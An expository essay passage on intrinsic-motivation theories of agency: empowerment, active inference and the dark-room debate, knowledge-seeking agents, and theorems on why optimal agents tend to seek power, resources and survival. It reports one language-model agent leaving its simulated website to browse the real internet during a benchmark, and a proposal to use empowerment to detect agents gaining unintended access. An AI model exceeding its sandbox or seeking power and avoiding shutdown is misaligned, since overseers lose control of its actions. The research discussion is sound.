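The best-known experiment in *Keep Your Options Open* uses a cart with a hinged pole, the same kind of system that Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated five years later. At each step the agent could push the cart left or right with a fixed force. Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment as the amount of information that ten pushes could carry to the pole's final angle. For a pole starting at rest, empowerment was highest when the pole was upright and dropped abruptly to zero beyond a critical angle, where the pole would fall whatever the agent did.

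They then let the agent choose, at each step, the push that led to the state with the highest expected empowerment. The agent balanced the pole, though nobody had given it that task. This result was not obvious, because a pole that leans to one side but is already swinging back has slightly more empowerment than an upright one, by 0.07 bits. The agent balanced the pole because it had no way to reach and hold those leaning states.

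The researchers chose the pole's angle as the only thing the agent observed at the end of each sequence. In doing so, they came close to telling the agent which part of the world matters, though not what to do with it. The result is still impressive because they used the same formula for very different problems. In one, they evolved sensors for an agent that moved around a grid with a signal source at its centre, and scored each sensor by the empowerment it gave. Agents within 11 cells of the source evolved compact sensors that registered roughly where the source was, while from 12 cells outwards the best sensors were thin arcs that registered only its direction.

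In the third experiment, a Sony AIBO robot dog tilted its head at random and measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. The researchers sometimes put a book there. They searched for a two-state memory that would raise the robot's average empowerment, and the best memories tended to track whether the book was present. The search used only the robot's actions and distance readings.

The 2005 papers also compare empowerment with a measure the agent was never given, the average distance from a cell to all the others. In a maze of 100 cells, those with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance, which makes them good places to wait if you don't know where you will have to go. Salge and colleagues report that later work found a similar pattern in random networks, but the pattern broke down when something important, such as a box the agent could push, lay beyond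 the horizon. Further experiments extended the approach to other moving systems with continuous states and, according to *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* (2013), showed that empowerment was a workable objective there too.

### Language-model agents

Recent work also uses empowerment to measure ability. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied language models that browse websites and use software tools. They estimated how much information each action carried about the states that followed, and compared this with how well the agents did at tasks such as finding the price range of a photo printer. The agents were given their tasks, but the estimate used only their actions and observations, without information about goals or success.

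The original measure from Klyubin and colleagues takes the maximum over everything an agent could do, so a clever and a stupid agent with the same body in the same place have the same empowerment. Song and colleagues instead use the actions the agent actually takes. Their version therefore measures skill, and an agent can score highly on it without wanting control.

On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the researchers compared four models, including GPT-4o and o3. On three of the four types of site, agents with higher empowerment also tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94 (1 would mean the same order on both measures). The shopping sites showed no such relation, perhaps because their tasks required reasoning about prices rather than navigation. When the researchers pooled all the sites, the correlation fell to a modest 0.39, but measures of variety,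 such as the entropy of the states an agent visits, correlated even more weakly with reward, at between −0.04 and 0.16.

The contrast was sharper on τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests. Empowerment correlated with reward at 0.71, while the entropy of visited states correlated with it at −0.71 because the more capable models made fewer different tool calls. The test included only three sizes of one model, so the exact figures don't mean much. Their opposite signs do support the distinction between control and randomness, since an agent can act in many different ways without making progress.

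Some behaviour raised a model's estimated empowerment without helping it complete its tasks. On the retail part of τ-bench, where all the models did very badly, the smaller ones invented many different invalid tool calls. Different calls produced different error messages, so the estimator credited these models with control. In a sense they had it, just as the animal in the dark has control over its flash. On the Reddit tasks, one model left the simulated site in 40% of its attempts and browsed the real internet, which raised its empowerment score while it failed its tasks. Song and colleagues themselves point out that one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

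They also changed one of the websites so that agents had to find a username and password before they could start work. Empowerment rose when an agent typed a correct password but not a wrong one. Logging in earned no reward itself, but agents had to do it before they could earn any, so it was a clear instrumental goal. The researchers suggest using such increases in empowerment to detect agents that are gaining access to more than their designers intended.

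### Why its authors recommend it

Klyubin and colleagues began with a problem about evolution. A single mistake can kill an animal, and its death gives the species very little information about which of countless possible behaviours are good. An animal would do better if its immediate surroundings gave it a signal that usually pointed towards survival. They noticed that sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all increase what the owner can do. In the board game Othello, too, players do better on average if they keep more moves available. Empowerment was their attempt at a common measure of these advantages. It also gives an agent a reason to avoid death, because a dead agent's actions all have the same effect, which makes its empowerment zero.

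This is an argument for empowerment as a means. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. They explain that empowerment is a proxy for preparedness, which is itself a proxy for an organism's prospects of surviving and reproducing. The title *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* also places empowerment second to specific goals, since other things are not equal when an agent has something specific to do. In that paper, the advice to seek money, power and control applies "if one doesn't know what to do". The 2008 paper similarly proposes empowerment as a guide when an organism has no overwhelming inbuilt drives.

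Salge and colleagues hypothesize that evolved organisms behave as if they maximized empowerment when they have no specific goals, that evolution tends to increase empowerment, and that the motive helps artificial agents with a range of tasks. None of these hypotheses defines intelligence. They could all be true even if some highly intelligent agents didn't care about control, and disproving them wouldn't change what the word "intelligent" means. Empowerment becomes a drive-based definition of intelligence only if someone adds that being intelligent consists in pursuing it, and its originators did not add that.

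Empowerment can still be a final goal for a particular agent. Salge and colleagues compare such motives to pain. Animals evolved to feel pain because avoiding it helps them survive, but a burned animal pulls away because the burn hurts, without working out how fire affects its chances of survival. Similarly, the agent with the cart and pole had no further purpose for its control over the pole, whatever purpose its designers had, and it would go on seeking control even if control stopped being useful for survival.

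The 2008 paper makes the more ambitious claim that more specific tasks build on the preferences that empowerment creates or ultimately emerge from them. Its example is a predator that loses empowerment in the short run by spending energy on a chase, but gains it in the long run because a meal keeps it alive. This works for goals that help an agent keep going, but much less well for another goal the paper mentions, making the pole fall to the right. Klyubin and colleagues reply that an upright pole is a good place to start, because an agent can easily let it drop to the right but can't easily raise it again. This is a good reason to hold the pole upright until the agent has a goal. But an agent with no motive except empowerment would never let the pole fall, and Salge and colleagues accept that such an agent will not seek out a goal state that offers it little control.

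Empowerment also does little to make an agent learn. An agent needs a model of what its actions will do to calculate its empowerment, but it gets no direct reward for improving that model. Salge and colleagues say that an agent with high empowerment is in a perfectly satisfactory position by this measure, even if it knows little about its surroundings. They therefore see empowerment as a complement to theories of curiosity, in which agents seek out what they don't yet know.

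## Intelligence as reducing uncertainty

In the theory of active inference, unlike in empowerment theory, an agent gains directly from learning about its world. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, who developed the theory with many colleagues, co-wrote a definition of intelligence based on it. Active inference is part of a wider framework, the free energy principle, which holds that living things survive by avoiding surprise. Critics have asked why animals don't then find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

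### Surprise and free energy

"Surprise" is a technical term here and doesn't require anybody to feel surprised. If a model gives an observation $o$ the probability $p(o)$, the surprise of $o$ is $-\log_2 p(o)$ bits. Heads on a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit, and an outcome with a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits.

The probabilities come from a generative model, which describes how hidden causes produce what an agent observes. Rain, for example, is a hidden cause of the tapping that someone hears from behind closed curtains. To calculate the surprise of the tapping exactly, the listener would have to consider every possible cause of it, which is impractical in a realistic model. Friston's theory therefore uses variational free energy, which is easier to calculate and never smaller than the surprise. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives two equivalent forms of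 it:

$$F = D_{KL}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big] - \log_2 p(o)$$

$$F = D_{KL}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\big[\log_2 p(o\mid s)\big]$$

- $s$ is the hidden cause, and $q(s)$ is what the agent currently believes about it.
- $p(s)$ is what the model assumed about the cause before the observation, and $p(s\mid o)$ is what it implies afterwards.
- $p(o\mid s)$ is the probability of the observation if the cause is $s$.
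- $D_{KL}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, in bits. It is zero if they are the same.

In the first form, free energy is the surprise plus the error in the agent's beliefs. In the second, it is "complexity" minus "accuracy". Complexity is how far the agent has moved from its earlier beliefs, and accuracy is how well its new beliefs account for the observation.

Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and the listener hears tapping with probability 3/4 if it is raining and 1/4 if it isn't. The overall probability of tapping is 1/2, so its surprise is 1 bit.

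| Belief in rain after the tapping | Complexity | Minus accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (no change) | 0 bits | 1.21 bits | 1.21 bits |
| 3/4 (the correct update) | 0.19 bits | 0.81 bits | 1.00 bit |
| 1 (complete certainty) | 1.00 bit | 0.42 bits | 1.42 bits |

The correct update lowers the free energy to the surprise itself, and further thinking can't lower it any more. But the listener can still act to make later observations less surprising. According to the theory, perception reduces free energy by changing beliefs, and action reduces it by changing what the agent observes.

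### The definition

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead et al., 2022), which sets out a research programme for the AI company VERSES, defines intelligence as "the capacity to accumulate evidence for a generative model of one's sensed world". A model gains evidence when it predicts what the agent observes, so more evidence means less surprise. The introduction restates the definition as "the capacity of systems to generate evidence for their own existence".

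Friston and colleagues connect evidence for a model to evidence for existence through an argument about physical objects. An object remains distinct from its surroundings only while its boundary holds. They argue that in a changing world, the boundary holds only if the object can predict and control the conditions at the boundary, which requires at least an implicit model of what causes them. On this view, an object gathers evidence for its model simply by continuing to exist. They apply the idea to everything "from rocks to rockstars", though they add that rocks are not agents.

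This definition builds in a drive, although the word "capacity" makes it sound ability-based. Legg and Hutter let the environment determine what earns reward, whereas here the capacity is for one particular task. Friston and colleagues also write that model evidence is the only thing an agent needs to optimize, and they call curiosity, or the resolution of uncertainty, an "existential imperative" of intelligent systems. They conclude that to be intelligent is partly to be curious, and they expect AI to come closer to "genuine intelligence" when it starts asking us questions on its own initiative. An AI system that answered every question brilliantly but never wanted to know anything would apparently fall short.

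### Choosing between two restaurants

An agent that is planning ahead doesn't yet know what it will observe. It therefore chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, by Alex Kiefer, one of Friston's co-authors on the VERSES paper, derives an expression that we can write for a single step as

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 P(o)\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big[Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s\mid\pi)\big]\Big]$$

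Here $\pi$ is the plan, $Q$ stands for what the agent believes will happen if it follows the plan, and $P(o)$ stands for how strongly it prefers each observation. The first term is low if the plan is likely to lead to preferred observations. The second is the expected information gain, the amount by which the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs about the hidden state. For a plan with several steps, the agent adds up $G$ over the steps.

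A diner is choosing between two restaurants. The familiar one serves a good meal three times out of four, and eating there teaches the diner nothing new. The other has just opened, and its meals are equally likely to be all good or all bad, so the diner would learn which from a single meal, gaining exactly 1 bit of information. The diner's preferences take the form of a probability of good meals.

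| $P$(good meal) | $G$ for the familiar restaurant | $G$ for the new restaurant | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.00 − 0 = 1.00 | 1.00 − 1 = 0.00 | New |
| 3/4 | 0.81 − 0 = 0.81 | 1.21 − 1 = 0.21 | New |
| 63/64 | 1.52 − 0 = 1.52 | 3.01 − 1 = 2.01 | Familiar |

In the first row, the diner has no preference between good and bad meals, so only information affects the choice. In the second, the diner prefers good meals but still accepts a lower chance of getting one in order to learn something. The choice changes when $P$(good meal) passes 16/17, because the risk of another bad meal then outweighs what the diner would learn.

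Now suppose the diner is leaving town tonight and will never return. By the usual measure of the value of information, which Bostrom gives, learning about the new restaurant is worth nothing because it can't improve any later decision. If the diner were staying another night, the information would be worth something, because trying the new restaurant first would raise the chance of a good meal on the second night from 3/4 to 7/8. But in the table, the information is worth 1 bit in both cases. The formula rewards learning about the hidden state for its own sake, even if it never helps the diner get anything else.

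### How goals enter the theory

$P(o)$ has the form of a prediction. Friston and colleagues describe it as a measure of how likely it is that "this would happen to me", and say that these expectations define the kind of thing an agent is. Some are very precise, such as not being eaten, while others are loose, such as a preference for coffee in the morning when tea would also do.

This form can express a very wide range of goals. If an agent assigns a numerical utility $U(o)$ to each of a finite number of observations, we can set $P(o)$ proportional to $2^{U(o)}$. The first term of $G$ then equals a constant minus the expected utility, so minimizing it maximizes expected utility. For Omohundro's chess robot, we would give a high probability to winning positions, and for Bostrom's grain counter, to a growing tally. In Bayesian reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect reward while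 tracking its uncertainty. Friston and colleagues treat this as the special case in which the preference for one outcome, called reward, is very precise and the preferences for all the others are very imprecise.

In some versions of active inference, an agent's preferences concern only its own observations, so it can't directly want something it will never observe, such as its grandchildren's happiness after its death. Other versions put the preferences on hidden states instead. If we multiply all of an agent's utilities by a thousand, it still wants the same things in the same order, but it will hardly ever give up any of them for a bit of information. So active inference allows agents with almost any final goal and very little curiosity in practice, which fits poorly with the claim that curiosity is part of what makes something intelligent.

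### The dark room

If an agent only wants to avoid surprise, it seems it should stay in a dark, empty room. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) discusses this objection through a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Christopher Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark), who don't end up agreeing.

Thornton presents the objection as a dilemma. If an agent measures surprise simply by how often it receives different sensory data, it should go to the least stimulating place it can find and never move again. If it can measure surprise by any model whatsoever, the theory becomes true by definition. He imagines four camera robots at a football stadium, all of which see a pink blob and reduce their surprise in different ways:

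- The first expects to see solid objects in ordinary light, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view.
- The second takes its probabilities from the image itself, finds nothing surprising and stays put.
- The third expects texture, so it wanders off and settles in front of a tartan flag in a back room.
- The fourth understands football, recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

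Friston replies that surprise always depends on a model. He distinguishes the entropy of sensory data $s$, written $H(s)$, from the average surprise of the data under the agent's model $m$, written $H(s\mid m)$. Suppose a meadow shows an animal four equally common scenes, while a dark room always looks the same. The entropy is 2 bits in the meadow and zero in the room. But if the animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1/64 and divides the rest equally among the four scenes, each look at the room carries 6 bits of surprise and each look at the meadow about 2. The animal therefore leaves the room. Cave animals stay in the dark because evolution has given them models that predict it. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* dismisses the problem as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

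This explains how an agent that minimizes surprise can leave the room. But the explanation depends on the agent's model, and Clark asks where that model comes from. Friston answers that evolution selects models too, and that each environment has one best model, the one with the lowest free energy. Clark objects that a wood contains many kinds of animal, each adapted in its own way, and doubts that we can use the principle to tell which is best. Friston replies that we could use it to rank them by their average surprise. He accepts that "minimize surprise" is a "tautological truism", since agents that keep to unsurprising states are in those states often. But he argues that the free energy principle explains how animals minimize surprise, including why they need to perceive.

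### Sun and Firestone's exchange with its defenders

In *The Dark Room Problem*, the psychologists Sun and Firestone (2020) revive the objection against predictive processing, a family of theories in which the mind's basic aim is to minimize prediction error. They first reject the easy answer that hunger would drive a person out of the room. Hunger in a dark room is perfectly predictable, because it gets steadily worse until the person dies. A theory that allows only one motive has to explain why minimizing prediction error would make anyone go and eat.

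Sun and Firestone also question the answer that people leave dark rooms because they expect not to stay in them. If we can explain leaving the room by a prediction that we will leave, we can explain giving to charity by a prediction that we will be charitable, and so on for any behaviour. They compare this with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied that such claims are either false or empty, and Sun and Firestone think the same is true of explanations based on self-prediction.

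Uncertainty reduction also has trouble explaining why a thirsty person drinks. If she predicts that she will drink, she can remove the error by drinking or by predicting instead that she won't. If the prediction is fixed and makes her drink, it is hard to see how anyone ever fasts or goes on hunger strike. Adding an exception for every such case would turn the prediction into an after-the-fact description of what people do.

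Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, answered that agents make "optimistic predictions". The body still predicts adequate blood sugar during a famine, and this drives the search for food. Whether an agent acts on a prediction or revises it depends on the prediction's precision, which is roughly the agent's confidence in it. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations temporarily have higher precision than signals from the body. A child who expects to be brilliant at mathematics may discover that she isn't and lower her expectations, so an expectation that had worked as a goal comes to work as a belief. Van de Cruys and colleagues therefore see no essential difference between goals and predictions. They add that ordinary explanations can be circular too, such as the explanation that people do charitable things because they want to act charitably.

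In a second reply, *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argued that an agent with a long future should minimize expected free energy, which includes the information-gain term. Such an agent leaves the room to learn about the world, even though this temporarily increases its errors, because what it learns will help it avoid larger errors later. They admitted that this might not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail, and described the free energy principle as a framework that generates testable models, such as models of eye movements, rather than a testable hypothesis itself.

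In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone doubted that anyone would stay in the dark room even with a drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. They argued that a prediction counts as optimistic only because the person wants it to come true, so the appeal to optimism brings desires back in. They also pointed out that many predictions are pessimistic. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may bring less cash to prevent it, and an investor who predicts a crash doesn't try to cause one. They objected to Seth and colleagues' appeal to "the long term", which could mean a day or a lifetime, and noted that dying patients still take the trip they have always wanted.

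The formula for expected free energy offers an answer to the point about pessimism, because it contains two sets of probabilities. The drinker can have a high $Q$ for drinking too much, meaning she expects it, and a low $P$, meaning she doesn't want it. She will then look for a plan that avoids it. But this answer restores the distinction between belief and desire that Van de Cruys and colleagues wanted to remove. It is also harder to give in some versions of the theory. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* notes that many simulations specify preferences separately from the agent's model of the world, but that they don't have to, and that in one version the same model supplies both expectations and preferences. Such an agent would find it harder to expect something without also preferring it.

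The appeal to curiosity works only while there is something left to learn. Once an agent with no preferences had learned everything about the world outside, it would have no reason to leave the dark room or replay a favourite song. Seth and colleagues also treat information as a means of reducing later errors, which makes it an instrumental goal. However, the information term in the formula rewards the diner even on the last night in town.

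Klein (2020) argues more broadly in *Predictive Processing*, a letter he did not publish in a journal, that describing a phenomenon with great mathematical precision doesn't show that one has found its mechanism. That seems right about motivation. The theory's defenders have shown that they can write almost any motive as a prediction, which is a real mathematical achievement, but not that people want things because they predict them. And if the theory can represent every motive, we learn very little about what an agent wants from "reduce surprise" alone, a difficulty that the conflation charge takes up.

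### Agents that want only knowledge

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Laurent Orseau (2011) designs an agent whose only final goal is to learn about its world. He places it halfway between AIXI, an agent that maximizes reward, and Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction based on the lengths of programs. Orseau's agent tries to explore its world completely and needs no teacher to give it rewards.

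The first version did this by seeking observations it had considered improbable. That works in a deterministic world, where an unpredicted observation always helps to tell one possible world from another. But in a world with real randomness, the agent might stare at the static on a badly tuned television forever, as Orseau explained in an interview with MIRI, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013).

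*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) corrects this by having the agent maximize expected information gain, the amount by which it expects to change its beliefs about which world it is in. If the new agent already knows that a coin is fair, it places no value on another toss, whereas the earlier agent would value each toss at 1 bit. The authors prove that the new agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. Safety is an instrumental goal for this agent, which avoids traps it could never escape because being trapped would limit what it could learn.

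Most agents have to decide when to stop exploring and use what they know. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that knowledge-seeking agents don't have to, because exploring is their only goal. They resemble the diner in the first row of the table, who doesn't care how the food tastes. An active inference agent with equal preferences for every observation also seeks only information. If its preferences are unequal, it may accept less information to get observations it prefers.

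Orseau called his agent "a new model of intelligence", but the mathematics doesn't require treating it as a definition of intelligence. On Armstrong's view of intelligence as efficiency, the agent is a very efficient one whose final goal happens to be knowledge. Hutter, who wrote an ability-based definition of intelligence with Legg, also helped design the later version of this agent. The two projects are compatible, because one can build an agent that seeks information above all without holding that every intelligent agent must do so.

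### A common formula for three theories

In *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* (2025), Kiefer argues that empowerment, active inference and the maximum occupancy principle are versions of a single idea. He says that in each, an agent keeps something as varied as possible while respecting a constraint.

With empowerment, the variety is in the agent's actions, and the constraint is that their results must remain distinguishable. The mutual information between actions $A$ and observations $O$ is $H(A) - H(A\mid O)$. The first term rewards varied actions, and the second penalizes actions that nobody could identify from their results. Kiefer also cites a result that empowerment is a special case of active inference when all plans are equally risky, meaning that their expected outcomes differ from the preferred ones by the same amount.

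For active inference, he uses a formula that covers the choice between plans:

$$\mathcal{F}[Q] = \mathbb{E}_{Q(\pi)}\big[G(\pi)\big] - H\big(Q(\pi)\big)$$

Here $Q(\pi)$ is the probability that the agent gives plan $\pi$. The agent minimizes the whole expression by making each plan's probability proportional to $2^{-G(\pi)}$, with $G$ in bits. Plans with a lower $G$ are therefore more likely, but the agent still varies what it does. For the diner in the second row, $G$ was 0.81 for the familiar restaurant and 0.21 for the new one, so the diner would choose the new restaurant about 60% of the time and the familiar one about 40%.

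Maximum occupancy is the hardest to fit into this pattern because its agents maximize entropy with no stated constraint, though Kiefer thinks there is a hidden one. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' simulations give death zero entropy, so the agents avoid it. But a real body decays after death and mixes with its surroundings, which raises entropy, so an agent that valued every kind of entropy should find death attractive. The simulated agents avoid death only because the model separates an agent's actions from the rest of the world and requires that an agent exist and be able to act. Kiefer's argument is a strong objection to the claim that a wish to survive follows from entropy alone, though a defender could reply that the principle was always about the variety of an agent's own behaviour.

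Despite the common form, the three kinds of agent don't all want the same thing, since noise can attract a maximum occupancy agent but not an empowerment agent. Kiefer notes that giving the variety of states a negative weight would make a maximum occupancy agent behave roughly like an empowerment agent, but he says this departs from the spirit of the theory.

Kiefer calls constrained entropy maximization the "kernel of intelligence and agency" and concludes that exploration is at least as fundamental as the pursuit of useful outcomes. The mathematics does not settle this. The diner's 60–40 split gives the most variety possible without a higher average $G$, and it also gives the lowest average $G$ possible without less variety. It would therefore be right both for someone who wanted variety but accepted a limit on average $G$, and for someone who wanted a low $G$ but had to keep some variety.

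## How many final goals recommend keeping options and gathering information

An agent that doesn't value variety or knowledge for its own sake may still want open options and good information because they help it achieve other goals. We can estimate how common these reasons are by describing a choice, drawing final goals at random, and counting the goals for which the best choice is to keep options open or learn more. The result depends on what the agent must give up to keep the options or get the information, who will choose among the options later, and how we draw the goals.

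### A tree with four outcomes

Suppose an agent has to go left or right. Left leads to outcome A. Right leads to a junction, where the agent can choose outcome B, C or D. The agent knows what it wants but we don't, so we represent its goal by giving each outcome a random value, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. We assume for now that the agent cares only about which outcome it reaches.

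Each outcome has the same chance of being the agent's favourite, so going right is best for 3/4 of goals. The average value of A is 0.5, while the average value of the best of B, C and D is 0.75.

These figures change if we draw goals differently. If B, C and D are three shades of green that the agent always values equally, going right is best for only half of goals. If half of all agents want A most, and we draw the other half's goals as before, going right is best for 3/8 of agents.

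It also matters who or what makes the choice at the junction.

| What happens at the junction | Average value of going right | Share of goals for which right is best |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses | 0.75 | 3/4 |
| Chance picks B, C or D with equal probability | 0.50 | 1/2 |
| The agent's tastes have reversed by then, and it chooses by the new ones | 0.25 | 1/4 |

In the second row, the three futures are as unpredictable as possible, but the agent gains nothing on average because it can't choose between them. So the count favours control, which empowerment measures, rather than variety alone, which is enough to raise causal path entropy.

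The economist David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, used similar mathematics for people who are unsure what they themselves will want. A customer chooses a menu today and a dish from it tomorrow. Kreps gives the menu $M$ the value

$$V(M) = \sum_{s} \max_{z \in M} u(z,s)$$

where $s$ is a mood she might be in tomorrow and $u(z,s)$ is how much she would enjoy dish $z$ in that mood, multiplied by the probability of the mood. If she is equally likely to want fish or steak, and only the dish she wants has any value to her, a menu with both is worth 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and a menu with one of them is worth 1/2. A dish that she would never choose adds nothing.

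Kreps proved that this formula fits anyone who can rank all the menus consistently and meets two conditions. First, she never ranks a menu below a shorter one that it contains. Second, if adding certain dishes to a menu makes no difference to her, adding them to a larger menu that contains the original makes no difference either. Such a person behaves as if she wanted flexibility only because she doesn't know her future tastes. But the first condition assumes that adding dishes never makes a menu worse, so the theorem gives no reason to criticize someone who would rather keep dessert off the menu.

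### POWER and the meaning of "most goals"

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed a theory of this kind for agents that move through a world over time. The world has a finite number of states, and a goal is a reward function $R$, which gives a number for each state. They define the POWER of a state $s$ as

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V_R^{*}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

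- $\mathcal D$ is the distribution from which we draw the goals.
- $\gamma$ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
- $V_R^{*}(s,\gamma)$ is the greatest total discounted reward that an agent with goal $R$ can expect to collect if it starts in $s$.
- $R(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$ now. The formula subtracts it because the agent is already there and can't change it.
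- $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one other state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two. If the agent in our tree stays forever in whichever outcome it reaches, A has a POWER of 1/2 and the junction has a POWER of 3/4.

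The agents in this theory aim for whatever $R$ rewards, not for POWER. POWER measures how good a state is, on average, for agents with goals drawn from $\mathcal D$, so it depends heavily on $\mathcal D$. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal in the distribution is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER.

They reduce this dependence by comparing each goal with its rearrangements, which are all the reward functions made by reassigning its rewards among the states. In their sense, an action is better for "most" goals if, whatever reward function we start with, at least as many rearrangements make the action strictly better as make it strictly worse. They apply the same test to distributions of goals.

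For example, suppose the four outcomes in the tree have the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Going right is best in 18 of the 24 possible arrangements, and going left is best in the other 6. If one outcome is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, going right is best in three arrangements and going left in one. If three outcomes are worth 1 and the last is worth 0, going right is strictly better in one arrangement and makes no difference in the other three. "Most" is therefore weaker here than in ordinary speech, because it allows for ties and doesn't specify a percentage.

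Proposition 6.9, the main result about options, compares two actions, $a$ and $a'$, available in state $s$. Each way the agent could behave after taking an action determines how much discounted time it would spend in each state, which Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution. Let $F_a$ be the set of visit distributions available after $a$, and $F_{a'}$ the set available after $a'$. $F_a$ contains a copy of $F_{a'}$ if swapping some pairs of states turns every member of $F_{a'}$ into a member of $F_a$. If it does, the following results hold.

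1. If the agent can't return to $s$ after taking $a'$, then $a$ leads to at least as much expected POWER as $a'$ for most distributions of goals with bounded rewards. This holds for every discount rate from 0 to 1.
2. If the agent can reach the states that follow $a$ or $a'$ only by taking one of these actions in $s$ (or an action with the same effect), then $a$ is at least as likely to be optimal as $a'$ for most distributions of goals. This also holds for every discount rate from 0 to 1.
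3. If $F_a$ also includes something outside the copy that is the single best option for some goal and discount rate, then the reverse of each claim is false for all discount rates strictly between 0 and 1.

We have to alter the tree slightly to apply this. In the original, the agent can reach A one step sooner than B, C or D, which might appeal to an impatient agent. If we add a corridor on the left, all four outcomes are two steps away, and we can swap the corridor with the junction and A with B. The left-hand route then becomes one of the right-hand routes, with C and D left over as extra options. For the original tree, we need Theorem 6.13, which concerns agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future and so ignore what happens on the way.

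Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to survival in the video game Pac-Man. In their example, going left kills Pac-Man and leads to a "game over" state that never changes. The other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run futures. For agents that maximize average reward, staying alive is therefore best under most reward functions, although most of these look nothing like the game's actual score.

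The option with more POWER is not always better for most goals, because POWER is an average over goals. Suppose that for 60% of goals, going left is worth 0.6 and going right is worth 0.5, and for the other 40%, going left is worth 0 and going right is worth 1. Going right has the higher average, 0.7 against 0.36, but going left is better for most goals.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetries Proposition 6.9 requires are hard to satisfy. Their theorems also apply only to agents that behave optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner extended the theory to many suboptimal ways of making decisions, provided that changing their parameters can redirect them towards different goals. He also found that the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

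### Resources

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2016) built a model of why agents with different goals would want resources, which Thorstad (2024) describes in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. In the model, the universe consists of a finite number of regions. At each step, the agent decides how to divide its resources among the regions and what to do in each one, and spending resources may bring in new ones. Its total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions. Roughly, the agent doesn't mind taking resources from a region it is indifferent to, and it prefers to strip any region of resources that will produce more utility elsewhere.

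Suppose an agent cares only about building bridges in one region, and another region contains a forest. If the agent can build with timber, it will cut down the forest. An agent that also values the forest will cut it down only when the bridges are worth more to it. So in the model, agents with very different goals have a reason to take resources, but the strength of that reason depends on what else they value. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds that the model relies on particular rules about how regions change and resources grow, which limits how far its results apply to other situations.

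### Free information

The statistician I. J. Good (1967) proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* that free information never reduces the expected utility of an agent that will use it well.

For example, suppose a bet pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the alternative is a sure payment of 0.6. The bet is worth 0.5 on average, so an agent with no further information takes the 0.6. An agent that can find out beforehand how the bet will end will bet if it would win and take the 0.6 otherwise. It then gets (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8 on average, so perfect information is worth 0.2.

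A tip that is right three times out of four is worth much less. The agent takes the bet after a favourable tip, when it is worth 0.75, and the sure 0.6 after an unfavourable one. The average is 0.675, so the tip adds 0.075. A tip that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even a favourable one only makes the bet as good as the sure payment.

In general,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid x]\Big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

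where $x$ is what the agent learns, $a$ is an action and $U(a)$ is its utility. On the left, the agent learns $x$ and then picks the best action. On the right, it has to pick without knowing $x$. The left side can't be smaller, because an informed agent can always do what it would have done anyway. Tarsney explains the theorem in terms of options: free information adds new plans of the form "do this if you learn that" and removes none of the old ones.

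Free information never has negative value, but that doesn't mean it has positive value for most goals. Suppose again that the values of winning, losing and the sure option are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, so that some agents would rather lose than win. If the sure option is the best of the three, the agent should take it, and if it is the worst, the agent should bet. Knowing how the bet will end therefore helps only if the sure option is in the middle, which is true for 1/3 of goals, and is worth nothing for the other 2/3. If getting this information lowers the value of every outcome by 0.05, it is worth getting for only about 17% of goals.

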